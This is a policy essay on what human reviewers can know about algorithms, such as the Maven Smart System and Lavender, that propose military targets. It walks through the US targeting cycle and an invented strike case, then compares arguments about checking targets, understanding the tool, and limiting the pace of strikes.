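# What human reviewers can see and know about the algorithms that propose military targets

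## Targeting systems and the people who review their output

Military targeting is the work of choosing what to attack, in what order and with which weapon. Analysts used to search for targets themselves in photographs, intercepted calls and informants' reports. Sensors now collect far more than analysts can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Several armed forces therefore use software that sifts the data and proposes people, vehicles and buildings as targets. The United States has the Maven Smart System, and Israel has used Lavender, which scores people by the threat they supposedly pose. Both governments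 say that a human approves every strike. How much that assurance is worth depends partly on what reviewers can find out about the software and the data behind it. A reviewer here is anyone who checks or approves a proposed target, from the analyst at the screen to the commander.

Programs of this sort are decision-support systems, which propose, rank or describe targets and leave the decision to a person. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* reproduces the US definition of an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further action by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also bases the distinction on whether a person makes the decision, so software can feed information to a weapon without making it autonomous. The distinction does not depend on artificial intelligence, since air-defence systems can be autonomous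 while running on simple rules. A decision-support system causes harm less directly, when the software misidentifies something and a person then believes it.

Policy has focused on weapons more than on the software that proposes targets. The Pentagon's directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to have interfaces "readily understandable to trained operators" and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. In 2026 the House Armed Services Committee proposed extending the directive to mission planning and target selection, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That suggests the directive largely doesn't cover software that only proposes targets. A presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and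 update the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. How to treat such decision-support software is also unsettled internationally, which is why SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, compared it with autonomous weapons on unintended harm, law and policy.

### From collection to damage assessment

The American procedure is the easiest to describe, because two of its manuals are public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the whole targeting cycle, and their *Target Development Standards* (2016) governs the checks on each target. Neither shows current practice exactly, because the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine in April 2026 and has not published it. Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that under the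 new doctrine AI could start some steps with human supervision, whereas the existing rules have a human start each one.

| Stage | Who looks | What they have in front of them | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Analysts, with software | Imagery, radar, intercepts, reports | Whether something deserves a closer look |
| Nomination | The proposing unit, then a separate quality-control reviewer | An electronic target folder: web pages and linked files on one person, place or object | Whether the folder meets the minimum standard |
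| Vetting | Intelligence agencies | The folder, its sourcing and their own intelligence | Whether the target is what the folder describes |
| Validation and legal review | A senior operations officer, usually, and a legal adviser | The folder, the agencies' votes, the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement | Whether attacking it would be lawful and useful |
| Weapon choice | Targeting staff | Construction, surroundings, weapons data | Which weapon to use, and the likely harm to civilians |
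| Approval | The commander | A briefing and a ranked list | Whether to approve, reject or amend the list |
| Strike | The attacking unit and its controllers | Orders and live sensor feeds | Whether the target is still there and still valid |
| Damage assessment | Analysts | Imagery and reports from after the strike | What the weapon hit, and whether to attack again |

Vetting matters most for catching a mistaken identification because it brings in people who did not build the target folder. The standard panel consists of the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Each agency votes within its own discipline to concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain. The agencies normally have ten working days, or 48 hours if the command asks for an expedited answer. A session should cover about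 20 targets.

A commander can skip vetting altogether. In their 2016 standards, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against this and warned of significantly higher operational risk. In their 2018 doctrine, they described vetting as optional and opposed requiring it for every target, arguing that universal vetting strains the agencies and takes attention away from the targets most at risk of misidentification. This is a reasonable way to ration scarce experts, but it assumes that someone can pick out the doubtful targets beforehand, and a target that software has misidentified with high confidence may look routine.

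During validation, the legal adviser considers whether striking the target, as the folder describes it, would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the folder describes a clinic as a barracks, careful legal reasoning will do little to correct the mistake.

The full sequence suits planned targets, which a command may hold on file for years. Former military officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said that human reviewers would normally recheck pre-selected sites in Iran in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Each command also sets an intelligence cut-off date, which limits how old the supporting information may be. A target whose information is too old comes off the list until it has been vetted and validated again.

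Targets of opportunity go through a faster loop (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), usually within the current 24-hour period. When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, the doctrine allows much shorter coordination and approval. Validation still applies, but there is no time for a ten-day vote by four agencies.

The manuals treat mistakes at these stages as serious. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights a warning, printed in bold in the standards, that careless target development can do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

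### How a model turns data into a nomination

Suppose a team wants software that finds rocket launchers in aerial photographs. The team gathers thousands of images, and people mark each one "launcher" or "not launcher". Those marks are the labels, and the images with their labels are the training data. The model is a mathematical function that takes an image $x$ and returns a score $s$ between 0 and 1:

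$$s = f(x; w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, the numbers inside the function, which in a modern model run to millions or billions. Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights, compares the model's scores with the labels, and nudges the weights to shrink the gap, over and over. In symbols, training looks for the $w$ that makes the total error

$$\sum_i L\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big)$$

as small as possible, where $y_i$ is the label on image $i$ and $L$ measures how far the score fell from it. Nothing in the formula refers to actual launchers. It refers only to labels, so if the annotators regularly mistook fuel trucks for launchers, a well-trained model will do the same.

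An outsider can learn little from the size of a training set alone. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) discuss a South Korean anti-tank missile whose algorithm was trained on more than 800,000 frames. They calculate that this amounts to between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of video, depending on the frame rate, and doubt that it is enough. Their arithmetic is right, but hours of footage is an odd measure, as they partly concede when they note that the developers probably chose the stills with care. A few thousand varied pictures of tanks under netting, in snow and beside tractors could well teach a model more than a day of film of one tank on a test range.

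The software nominates an object if its score $s$ is at or above a threshold $t$. Suppose a model scores 10,000 vehicles (the numbers are invented). It might flag 40 of them with the threshold at 0.9 and 300 with the threshold at 0.7, even though the model, its weights and the vehicles are the same. Testers also have to measure what share of the objects with a confidence score of 0.9 are launchers, because it may not be close to nine out of ten.

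The word "parameters" causes confusion because it is used for two different things. Engineers usually mean the weights. No reviewer reads these, and doing so would not help, because a single weight has no meaning that a person could check against a photograph. Officers and journalists often mean the settings, which include the threshold, the data sources switched on, the search area, the maximum age of the data, and the version of the model. People choose these settings, and they would mostly fit on a single screen. An official who says that nobody can understand the system's parameters may be right about the weights, but the reviewer could still be told the threshold.

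### Detectors, scorers and summarisers

The launcher model is an image detector. A reviewer who knows what a launcher looks like can often catch its mistakes by looking at the picture, if the picture is sharp and recent.

According to press reports summarised by Wood and colleagues, Lavender combined patterns of phone calls, message records, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person. A reviewer cannot check such a score against a picture of what a militant looks like. Each training label already depends on someone's judgement about who counts as a militant, and an aid worker or a taxi driver may have phone records much like a courier's.

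Language models read and write text. According to CSIS, they learn from broad sources such as web pages, books and code, whereas developers often train or fine-tune computer-vision models on specialised data for a specific task. Inside Maven, language models answer analysts' questions and quickly scan and summarise relevant documents, as Albergotti reports. A summary normally has no score and does not have to meet a threshold. It can leave out a caveat, merge two people with similar names or state something that no document supports, and still read as smoothly as a correct summary. To catch such errors, the reviewer has to open the documents, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

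Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. Face recognition, for example, raises concerns about false matches and bias related to people's appearance. With a program that transcribes and summarises intercepted speech, the concern is dialect, because a harmless local expression may sound suspicious to outsiders. One type of system can also process the output of another. According to CSIS, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns across them. A pattern built from wrong detections would contain their errors, and an analyst reading a written summary of it would be two steps removed from the images.

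### What there is to know about a nomination

A reviewer might want to know four things about a nomination.

- **The input data and its age.** Which image, intercept or record produced this nomination, when did the sensor collect it, and who last checked it? This is provenance, and it belongs to the individual case.
- **The training data and labels.** What examples did the model learn from, who labelled them, and do they resemble the place where the model is now searching? A detector that learned from desert images may do badly in a wet, green valley.
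- **The settings.** Where is the threshold, who put it there, and has it moved since last week?
- **The error rate.** How often is the system wrong, on what kind of object and in what conditions? One accuracy percentage can stand for several different quantities.

Only the input data is specific to the target. The other answers describe the system and would be the same, or nearly the same, for every target it nominates that day, so a reviewer could learn them once, in training or at the start of a shift. If the system is a language model, its training data is too vast for a reviewer to inspect, and the settings that matter are its instructions and the documents it was given to search.

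### One nomination, followed through

This case is invented, but its stages come from the American manuals. Early one morning a drone photographs a farm compound at a low angle, through haze. A long truck stands beside a shed. The detector gives "rocket launcher" a score of 0.81 and "crane truck" 0.13. Staff had lowered the threshold from 0.85 to 0.75 the week before because they were finding too few launchers.

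The analyst's screen shows a box around the truck, labeled "launcher". It doesn't show the alternative classification, "crane truck", or that the threshold has changed since last week. At the earlier setting, the system would not have marked the truck.

The analyst opens a target folder and adds a three-week-old intercepted call that places a member of an armed group in the village. The entry reads "probable rocket launcher at compound linked to the group". A later reader cannot tell from this entry that the identification began with software, or how much the word "probable" is based on the hazy picture and how much on the old call.

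The command asks for expedited vetting. The geospatial agency concurs, with the comment that the viewing angle is poor. Its analysts looked at the same photograph as the detector, so their vote adds a second reading but no new evidence. The National Security Agency concurs based on the same intercept. The Defense Intelligence Agency has no reporting on the compound and abstains, and the CIA does not answer in time. The legal adviser relies on the description of the target as a rocket launcher and correctly advises that a rocket launcher is a military objective.

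A staff officer then has a language model condense the folder into a one-page brief. It reads: "Rocket launcher at compound linked to the group. Agencies concur; one response outstanding." The brief omits the word "probable", the comment about the angle, the abstention and the age of the call. The commander sees this target as one line in a list of sixty, with coordinates, a weapon and an estimate of civilian casualties, and approves the list.

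Information can be lost even when everyone acts in good faith, because condensing is part of the procedure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff direct targeting staff to condense the "extensive, detailed target folders" into briefs, and a commander who had to read sixty folders would have time to approve few targets. The procedure also guards against some of the losses. Under the standards, sourcing is one of the nine elements that agencies vet, the votes and comments go into a database linked to the folder, and staff must tell the commander or the validating officer about a missing vote. But none of the nine elements is a model's score, its threshold or its training data. This omission is unsurprising because the standards date from 2016 and Project Maven began in 2017, and later editions may have corrected it.

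### Three reasons for not knowing

The commander in the invented case lacks several facts, for different reasons. One is how often the detector errs on hazy, low-angle pictures of farm vehicles. Perhaps nobody ever tested it on such pictures, in which case the error rate is not known to anyone, and finding it would require testing rather than a disclosure rule.

The contractor probably has a record of who labelled the training images and which countries the images came from, but it may treat that record as a trade secret, or the military may have classified it above the reviewer's clearance. In this case somebody is withholding the information, so the remedy is to change contracts and access rules. Outsiders easily confuse withheld information with information that doesn't exist, since they can hear "we cannot discuss that" whether or not there is a test report. They can also wrongly assume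 that reviewers know as little as they do. CSIS drew on unpublished documentation from Palantir, Maven's main contractor, and Wood and colleagues say that writing about the more secret systems takes some educated guesswork. Officers with clearances may see a good deal that neither source could.

The age of the intercepted call was in the folder, a click or two from the brief, but the commander had no time to look. Better links and clearer screens help a little, but more reviewers or fewer targets would help more.

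The pace of recent operations suggests that reviewers have little time. US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in about the first week of the 2026 war with Iran, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). They hit 1,000 of those in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. At about 20 targets a session, vetting 1,000 would take 50 sessions. The comparison is rough because many reviewers work in parallel, and a large share of the first day's targets may have been vetted long before the war. However, General Kurilla, a former head of US Central Command, described a system built to "dynamically prosecute" over a thousand targets every 24 hours, in remarks carried by ABC 17 News. That is less reassuring because dynamic targeting is the faster process.

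The tools are also getting faster. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reported on software agents meant to give commanders alternatives sooner. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covered a Washington hearing that September, where critics warned that AI targeting may produce results faster than people can authenticate them. If they are right, giving reviewers more information will do little unless they also get enough time to read it.

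## Three views of what a reviewer needs to know

Officials, lawyers and campaigners disagree about which of these gaps in a reviewer's knowledge matter. Military officials tend to say that reviewers have to check the target and can leave assessing the software to the people who tested it. Critics reply that nobody can tell how far to rely on a nomination without knowing what data the software was trained on, how staff have configured it and how often it errs. Other critics doubt that this knowledge would help much, because a reviewer who handles hundreds of targets a day has no time to use it. They want limits on the software's use, or on the pace or number of strikes. Many people hold more than one of these positions.

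### Checking the target

On one view, a reviewer needs to check only the target. A nomination is a lead, like a tip from an informant, and needs checking whatever its source. Once a reviewer has checked it properly, its origin matters little. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that a person checks the result of every step that involves AI. When journalists reported on Lavender two months later, the Israeli military replied that its information systems were "merely tools for analysts", who must examine each target independently. Officers quoted in those reports described much thinner checks. Neither Moore nor the military claimed that reviewers know the model's training data or error rate, and on this view they don't need to if they check the target well enough.

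Defenders also expect the software to improve human review. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, summarizes proponents' view that AI tools may improve commanders' grasp of a situation, lighten their mental load and speed their response. If so, analysts who spend less time scanning imagery would have more time to examine what the software finds.

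In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, the philosophers Wood and Rebera (2026) imagine security staff whose object detector flags an unarmed person as a threat. One of them watches the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. The check works even though nobody predicted the error or can explain it.

A little probability theory shows when a check like this is enough. Let $p$ be the system's precision, the share of its nominations that are right. Let $k$ be the strength of the reviewer's own evidence, meaning how many times likelier that evidence would be if the target were genuine than if it were not. After the check, the odds that the target is genuine are

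$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times k$$

Strictly, $k$ must describe objects the system has already flagged. The following example uses invented numbers to calculate the chance that the target is genuine.

| Reviewer's evidence | System with 90% precision | System with 50% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Clear new footage ($k = 200$) | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Vague old intercept ($k = 2$) | 95% | 67% |

A reviewer with the footage can almost ignore the difference between the two systems. With the intercept, about one target in twenty would be wrong under the better system and one in three under the worse one, and a reviewer who doesn't know the system's precision can't tell which rate applies. So the argument for checking only the target depends on strong evidence from outside the system.

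Such evidence is often hard to get. In the invented farm case, the geospatial agency had only the hazy photograph the detector had used. Evidence is even harder to get for software that scores people, because no picture can establish whether someone belongs to an armed group. The reviewer has to consult other records, which the software may already have used to produce the score.

Reviewers also check only what the software proposes. A reviewer could examine every nomination carefully and still not learn about the launchers the detector missed, or about a clinic missing from the map. CIGI therefore wants governments to study how these systems shape what commanders see, as well as how the technology works.

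Defenders can fairly reply that target folders built by hand have the same faults. Analysts also reuse each other's sources and overlook clinics, which is one reason armies vetted targets long before they had this software. The reply is weaker on scale, because if software multiplies nominations while the supply of independent evidence stays the same, there is less evidence for each one.

### The radar analogy and its limits

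A reviewer who checks only the target still needs some reason to take the software's leads seriously. Usually the reason is that the institution vouches for the tool, as it does for radar. Few radar operators could explain the mathematics that separates an aircraft from the clutter of waves and birds, but navies let them rely on the set because engineers built it to a specification, tested it and maintain it. It is fair to ask why an analyst who uses targeting software should have to know more.

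Wood (2026) makes a similar philosophical argument in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. He imagines an opaque military system that always works as intended across a great many test conditions. People would call it capable, and each further success would give them more reason to call it reliable, even though they couldn't follow its workings. He adds that people trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. The argument shows that trust doesn't require transparency, but the example assumes that the system has passed its tests in every condition that matters. That is hard to establish in practice, and a reviewer with a real nomination wants to know whether the tests covered conditions like today's.

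Radar operators also learn the range of their equipment, how rain affects it, what jamming looks like, and where it tends to show things that aren't there. They may know none of the theory, but they know how the set performs and when it fails. This kind of knowledge is most of what critics want target reviewers to have.

A radar measures where an object is and how fast it moves. Identifying the object is a separate step, which can go wrong even when the radar works perfectly. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world, although the known Iraqi threat would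 have justified much tighter ones. The board listed those criteria among the contributing factors, along with crew training that had paid too little attention to false alarms. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed as well. Even with radar, then, a classification setting and the crew's ignorance of its effects can contribute to a fatal mistake.

Targeting software also changes faster than a radar and does more kinds of work. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on autonomous weapons from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that trained models behave unpredictably in conditions unlike their training data. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a model within months or weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. Language models are even harder to compare with a radar. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old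 System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through the Maven Smart System during the 2026 war with Iran. A test range can cover most of the conditions a radar will meet, but it is much harder to test a language model on every question an analyst might type.

An institution can vouch for a tool only if it keeps track of what the tool does. The US Department of War was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, and said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. This answer covers only one set of strikes, and record-keeping may have improved since. But an army that cannot tell whether software contributed to a strike cannot count the software's errors in the field, so it would have to vouch for the software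 based on tests alone.

The Pentagon's policy directive requires more than institutional trust. Wood quotes its rule that relevant personnel must have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". The rule repeats one of the ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020 for all its AI, so it should apply to software that only proposes targets. Wood points out that the directive doesn't explain how anyone should acquire this understanding. The wording also leaves unclear who counts as relevant, so an official could read it as covering the commander, or only the engineers and testers.

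The best defence of the analogy may be to compare the reviewer to a pilot. Pilots read a manual, not their aircraft's test data, to learn limits such as the strongest crosswind in which they may land. Testers could likewise tell reviewers not to rely on a detector in haze, or on pictures taken below a certain angle. This would take little effort and suit reviewers with little time. But anyone who makes this defence also accepts much of the critics' case, because reviewers would learn something about the tool's errors from each limit.

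### Knowing the tool

Critics who want reviewers to know more point out that every reviewer has to decide how much weight to give a nomination and how much further checking it needs. Suppose two detectors each give a different truck a score of 0.81. One was trained on images of similar terrain, and its threshold has been 0.75 for a year. The other was trained on desert images, and someone lowered its threshold last week. The two nominations deserve different amounts of suspicion, but they could look identical on the reviewer's screen.

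In a 2024 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, a contributor wrote that AI systems can only be as effective as their training data, and that the "black-box problem" makes it impossible for people to understand properly how such systems reach their output. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks, states that armies are rapidly bringing AI into life-and-death choices, including selecting targets and weighing civilian harm. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the safeguards against civilian harm.

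"Understanding" a system can mean following how the model computed its output, or knowing how often it errs, on what and in which conditions. If nobody can follow the computation, as the ICRC's contributor says, then telling reviewers more about it will not help them, and the argument leads toward giving up such software for targeting. But testers can measure a model's performance without following its computation, for example by running the detector on a thousand pictures of known vehicles and counting the mistakes. So the demand that armies could realistically meet is for test results, settings and provenance.

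Knowing how an algorithm performs would also help reviewers focus their effort on the doubtful targets that most need vetting. For example, a reviewer who knows that a detector confuses crane trucks with launchers at low angles can send those cases for closer examination. Without this knowledge, reviewers have to examine every target equally or choose by intuition.

This argument also rests on assumptions. Someone must have tested the system in relevant conditions, or there are no figures to disclose. The figures must also apply to the case under review. A reviewer told that a system is right nine times in ten may be less careful even when haze has made it wrong half the time. Finally, reviewers must use the information well, which critics often assume they will. Wood warns that explanations of an output could create a false sense of security and make a user less likely to question it.

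Defenders of target-checking can add that studying the model's documentation leaves reviewers less time to examine the target. Learning facts about each nomination does take time from every review, but reviewers need to learn facts about the system only once.

### Knowing the tool through experience

In one version of this position, little of the reviewer's knowledge comes from documents. Wood compares an opaque AI system to a military dog. A handler cannot see why the dog acts as it does, but after months of training together has a feel for when it may misbehave. Wood wants soldiers to think of themselves as handlers of AI systems, and he applies this idea throughout a system's life.

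Handlers should join while engineers are still training the system. They should know the training data, see which mistakes the system makes and learn how engineers correct them. They should also try to trick or break it, because in Wood's view only first-hand experience of its limits justifies confidence in controlling it. In the field, the handler judges whether using the system would be lawful, halts a strike that looks too dangerous to civilians and is responsible for the outcome. Afterwards, the handler helps repair the system and has some say over retraining.

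Wood disagrees with the usual demands for transparency about the purpose of this knowledge. He argues that a handler needs to predict which situations will cause the system to fail, but doesn't need a mechanical account of why it produced an output. He doubts that software-generated explanations can meet this need, because they can be as opaque as the model itself, they help only people who already trust them, and a misleading explanation may damage trust more than no explanation would. He accepts that auditable processes can help a handler who is already familiar with the system.

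None of this gives an army a reason to keep its reviewers ignorant of the training data. Wood's handlers would have watched the system learn from that data, so they would know more about it than they could learn through most disclosure rules.

The weak point in Wood's argument is the step from familiarity to prediction. He observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, and takes this to show that trust rests on familiarity. In a footnote he concedes that the owners are not always as successful at predicting what the animal will do, and that prediction also takes some technical knowledge. That concession is serious for targeting, because a reviewer who trusts a system more without predicting its errors any better is more dangerous than one who is unfamiliar with it.

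Reviewers also need feedback to become familiar with an algorithm. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that people develop sound intuitions only where the environment has regular patterns and they have a chance to learn them. A dog handler finds out within seconds that the dog has followed the wrong scent, but an analyst who approves a person on the basis of a risk score may never find out whether the person was a militant. Reviewers could still get good feedback in training, on cases with known answers, so the approach looks more promising for vehicle detectors than for scores of people.

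Wood himself raises further difficulties. An army can network its AI systems, so one error may spread across many platforms at once, which doesn't happen with a dog. People also grow attached to machines. He cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who had tears in his eyes when he brought in a damaged robot for repair, and of another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one. Similarly, an analyst might be slow to doubt a model they helped train.

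Frequent retraining would erode the handler's knowledge. A second problem is that the commander who approves a list of sixty targets has probably never handled the detector. An army could address this by giving handlers a formal role in the procedure, with the power to stop a nomination. Wood's proposal implies a similar role, since he makes it the handler's job to halt a strike even when an officer has ordered the mission.

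Wood and Rebera put more weight on the person's character. They note that opacity depends partly on who is looking. An engineer may be able to follow a system that baffles an officer, although large machine-learning models remain partly opaque to everyone. They argue that people with good judgement and trained intuition can use such systems responsibly if they also have "minimal sufficient knowledge" of what the systems do. Knowledge of the tool cannot replace judgement, because a system may correctly identify an enemy combatant but miss the circumstance that would make a decent soldier hold fire.

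They therefore differ from the transparency camp in emphasis. They think that a search for technical fixes neglects abilities that armies already know how to train. Much then depends on how little knowledge is enough. In their video example, a reviewer needs almost none, because anyone can see whether a person is holding a weapon. A score based on phone records gives a reviewer less to judge by, and even a wise and courageous officer could not tell from it that the phone changed hands last month.

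The two papers share an author, so they do not independently support each other. Still, they make it hard to argue that a reviewer who cannot see inside the model knows nothing useful about it.

### Limiting use, pace or numbers

Wood and Rebera also describe judgement as a finite resource. Critics of the pace of modern targeting would agree, and they conclude that limits matter more than displays. Their argument reached Congress on 16 September 2026, at the hearing that Oliverio covered. The host was a bipartisan House body that cannot itself advance legislation. Its notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists "the erosion of meaningful human control" among the concerns and names five witnesses:

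- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston

Witnesses told the members that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported.

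Some of the witnesses or their organisations had already published their views. Feldstein (2026) argued in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* that the scale of AI-enabled conflict in Iran would test the limits of protecting civilians. Human Rights Watch has spent more than a decade researching and campaigning on the human cost of using force without meaningful human control. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls for companies and states to stop providing AI for the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. Its signatories believe this use of AI speeds up and enlarges assaults in ways that weaken accountability.

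The fear is that a reviewer under pressure will approve a recommendation without really checking it. Tech Policy Press describes how a language model might produce a partly invented intelligence assessment, which feeds into a recommendation that someone approves in seconds.

The number of targets alone doesn't prove that analysts failed to check them properly. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the Iran war, according to *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Suppose that a proper independent check takes one analyst two hours, which is a guess. The first day's 1,000 targets would then need 2,000 hours of work, or about 167 analysts on twelve-hour shifts, and a large command could find that many people.

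If ten commanders worked 24 hours without sleep to approve those 1,000 targets, each would have about 14 minutes per target. Adding analysts is easier than adding senior officers, so overload probably shows first at approval. More strikes also mean more errors, even with good reviewers. If they let through one misidentified target in a hundred, 13,000 strikes would include 130 mistakes.

Advocates of limits assume that slower targeting would be safer, which might be true if the same reviewers had more time per target. But an army without the software might also strike with poorer intelligence, or keep up the pace and skip some checks. Defenders of the software add that an enemy won't slow down to match. Even ARI accepts that there is a serious case for AI-enabled autonomy, since AI processes information at a scale and speed no human team can match. CNAS treats AI warfare as already here and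 asks how the Pentagon can manage its risks.

The argument from the enemy's speed is stronger for a ship under missile attack, which has only seconds to respond, than for a command planning a bombing campaign, which largely sets its own pace. US commanders could have spread the first day's targets over three days. They would have lost some surprise, and Iran would have had time to move its launchers. That may be a good reason to go fast, but it has to be weighed against the strikes that nobody had time to check.

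Different limits would also address different problems. A cap on the number of approvals per reviewer per shift would reduce overload but leave the software in place. A moratorium on AI-based targeting would remove the software, but a commander could still overload reviewers with target folders that analysts had built by hand. Halting the supply of models would do little about those that armies already have or can build. If overload is the problem, a cap is the more direct remedy. A moratorium makes more sense for someone who thinks the nominations themselves are too unreliable to use, and that argument concerns knowledge of the tool.

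Any rule that applies only to AI needs records of where an army used AI. The department's answer about Iraq suggests that it didn't always have such records. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) describes efforts in the Senate to regulate and restrict the Pentagon's use of AI, and finds important gaps in the protection of civilians.

### Where the views part

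The disagreement is over six questions, most of them factual. The answers may differ between a detector that finds trucks and a program that scores people.

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Can a reviewer check the target independently of the system? | The reviewer can largely ignore how the software works. | Approval mostly repeats the software's judgement, so its error rate becomes vital. |
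| Can the reviewer see the records behind the nomination, and are they current? | A careful person can catch an old map or a stale intercept. | A careful check may confirm an old mistake, the worry raised by the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. |
| Do the accuracy figures apply to the case in hand? | They help the reviewer decide how much more checking to do. | They may reassure the reviewer when doubt is in order. |
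| Do people decide better when they know more? | Armies should improve screens and training. | Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output with too little checking, may defeat disclosure, and time and staffing matter more. |
| Does the law require the reviewer to know about the tool? | A commander cannot leave the whole matter to engineers. | A reasonable check of the target may satisfy the law. |
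| Can an institution hold the knowledge for the reviewer? | Testers can set limits on use, and reviewers can follow them. | Reviewers need the knowledge themselves, or the army should not rely on the tool. |

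## What the Maven Smart System shows its users

Outsiders can probably learn more about the Maven Smart System than about any other targeting interface. Pentagon officials have demonstrated it on stage, soldiers have written about using it, and for her book *Project Maven*, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson interviewed many of the people who built it. Outsiders still have only a partial view, because the version that US forces fight with runs on classified networks and officials choose what to demonstrate.

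### Origin and scale

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to have software search drone video, which the US military was filming faster than people could watch it. According to Lawfare, the first demonstration used a model that a start-up had trained on unclassified drone video for $120,000, and it only put a white dot on the screen whenever a specific object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, who approved the project that April.

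Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, then turned to Palantir, a data-analytics company. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor had wanted a kind of Google Earth for war, with all the intelligence feeds on one digital map. The pilot that Palantir built over about six months became the Maven Smart System. The name "Maven" still covers a wider programme, including the recognition algorithms whose output appears on the map.

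US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting, which CSIS cites. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that every US combatant command now has the system. NATO acquired a version for its Allied Command Operations in March 2025, according to the Wikipedia entry *Project Maven*. Many of these users probably never approve a target, since people also use the platform for general planning and for sharing intelligence with allies.

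### What appears on the screen

At a Palantir conference in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, walked the audience through a strike. The most detailed written record is Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a machine-made transcript with descriptions of each screen, so some small details may be wrong.

The user starts from a map and can switch types of data on and off. According to published descriptions, the display outlines potential targets in yellow and no-strike sites, such as schools and hospitals, in blue. A clinic is outlined in blue only if someone has put it on the no-strike list. The public material doesn't show whether the user can see when someone last checked that list, or how old each type of data is.

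On live video, the software draws a box around each vehicle it detects. Manson told Hendrix that during an early trial in Somalia, the makers weighed a box against a solid blob, which might have hidden a weapon on someone's shoulder. The early boxes flickered because the model judged each frame separately and found the object in some frames but not others. Analysts found this distracting and quickly stopped using the software. But the flicker did carry some information, since an object detected in three frames out of ten deserves more doubt than one detected in all ten. A steady box removes the distraction, but it also removes this sign of uncertainty unless a score appears beside it. Flecto's descriptions of the 2026 screens mention no confidence score, threshold, model version or error rate next to the box.

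A person is then supposed to validate the label. Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer, described this step in 2023 in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. BAS-T is the part of Maven that searches satellite images. Analysts accept or reject each detection, and their answers also help improve the model. An analyst who wrongly accepts a detection can therefore pass along a false target and mislabel a training example.

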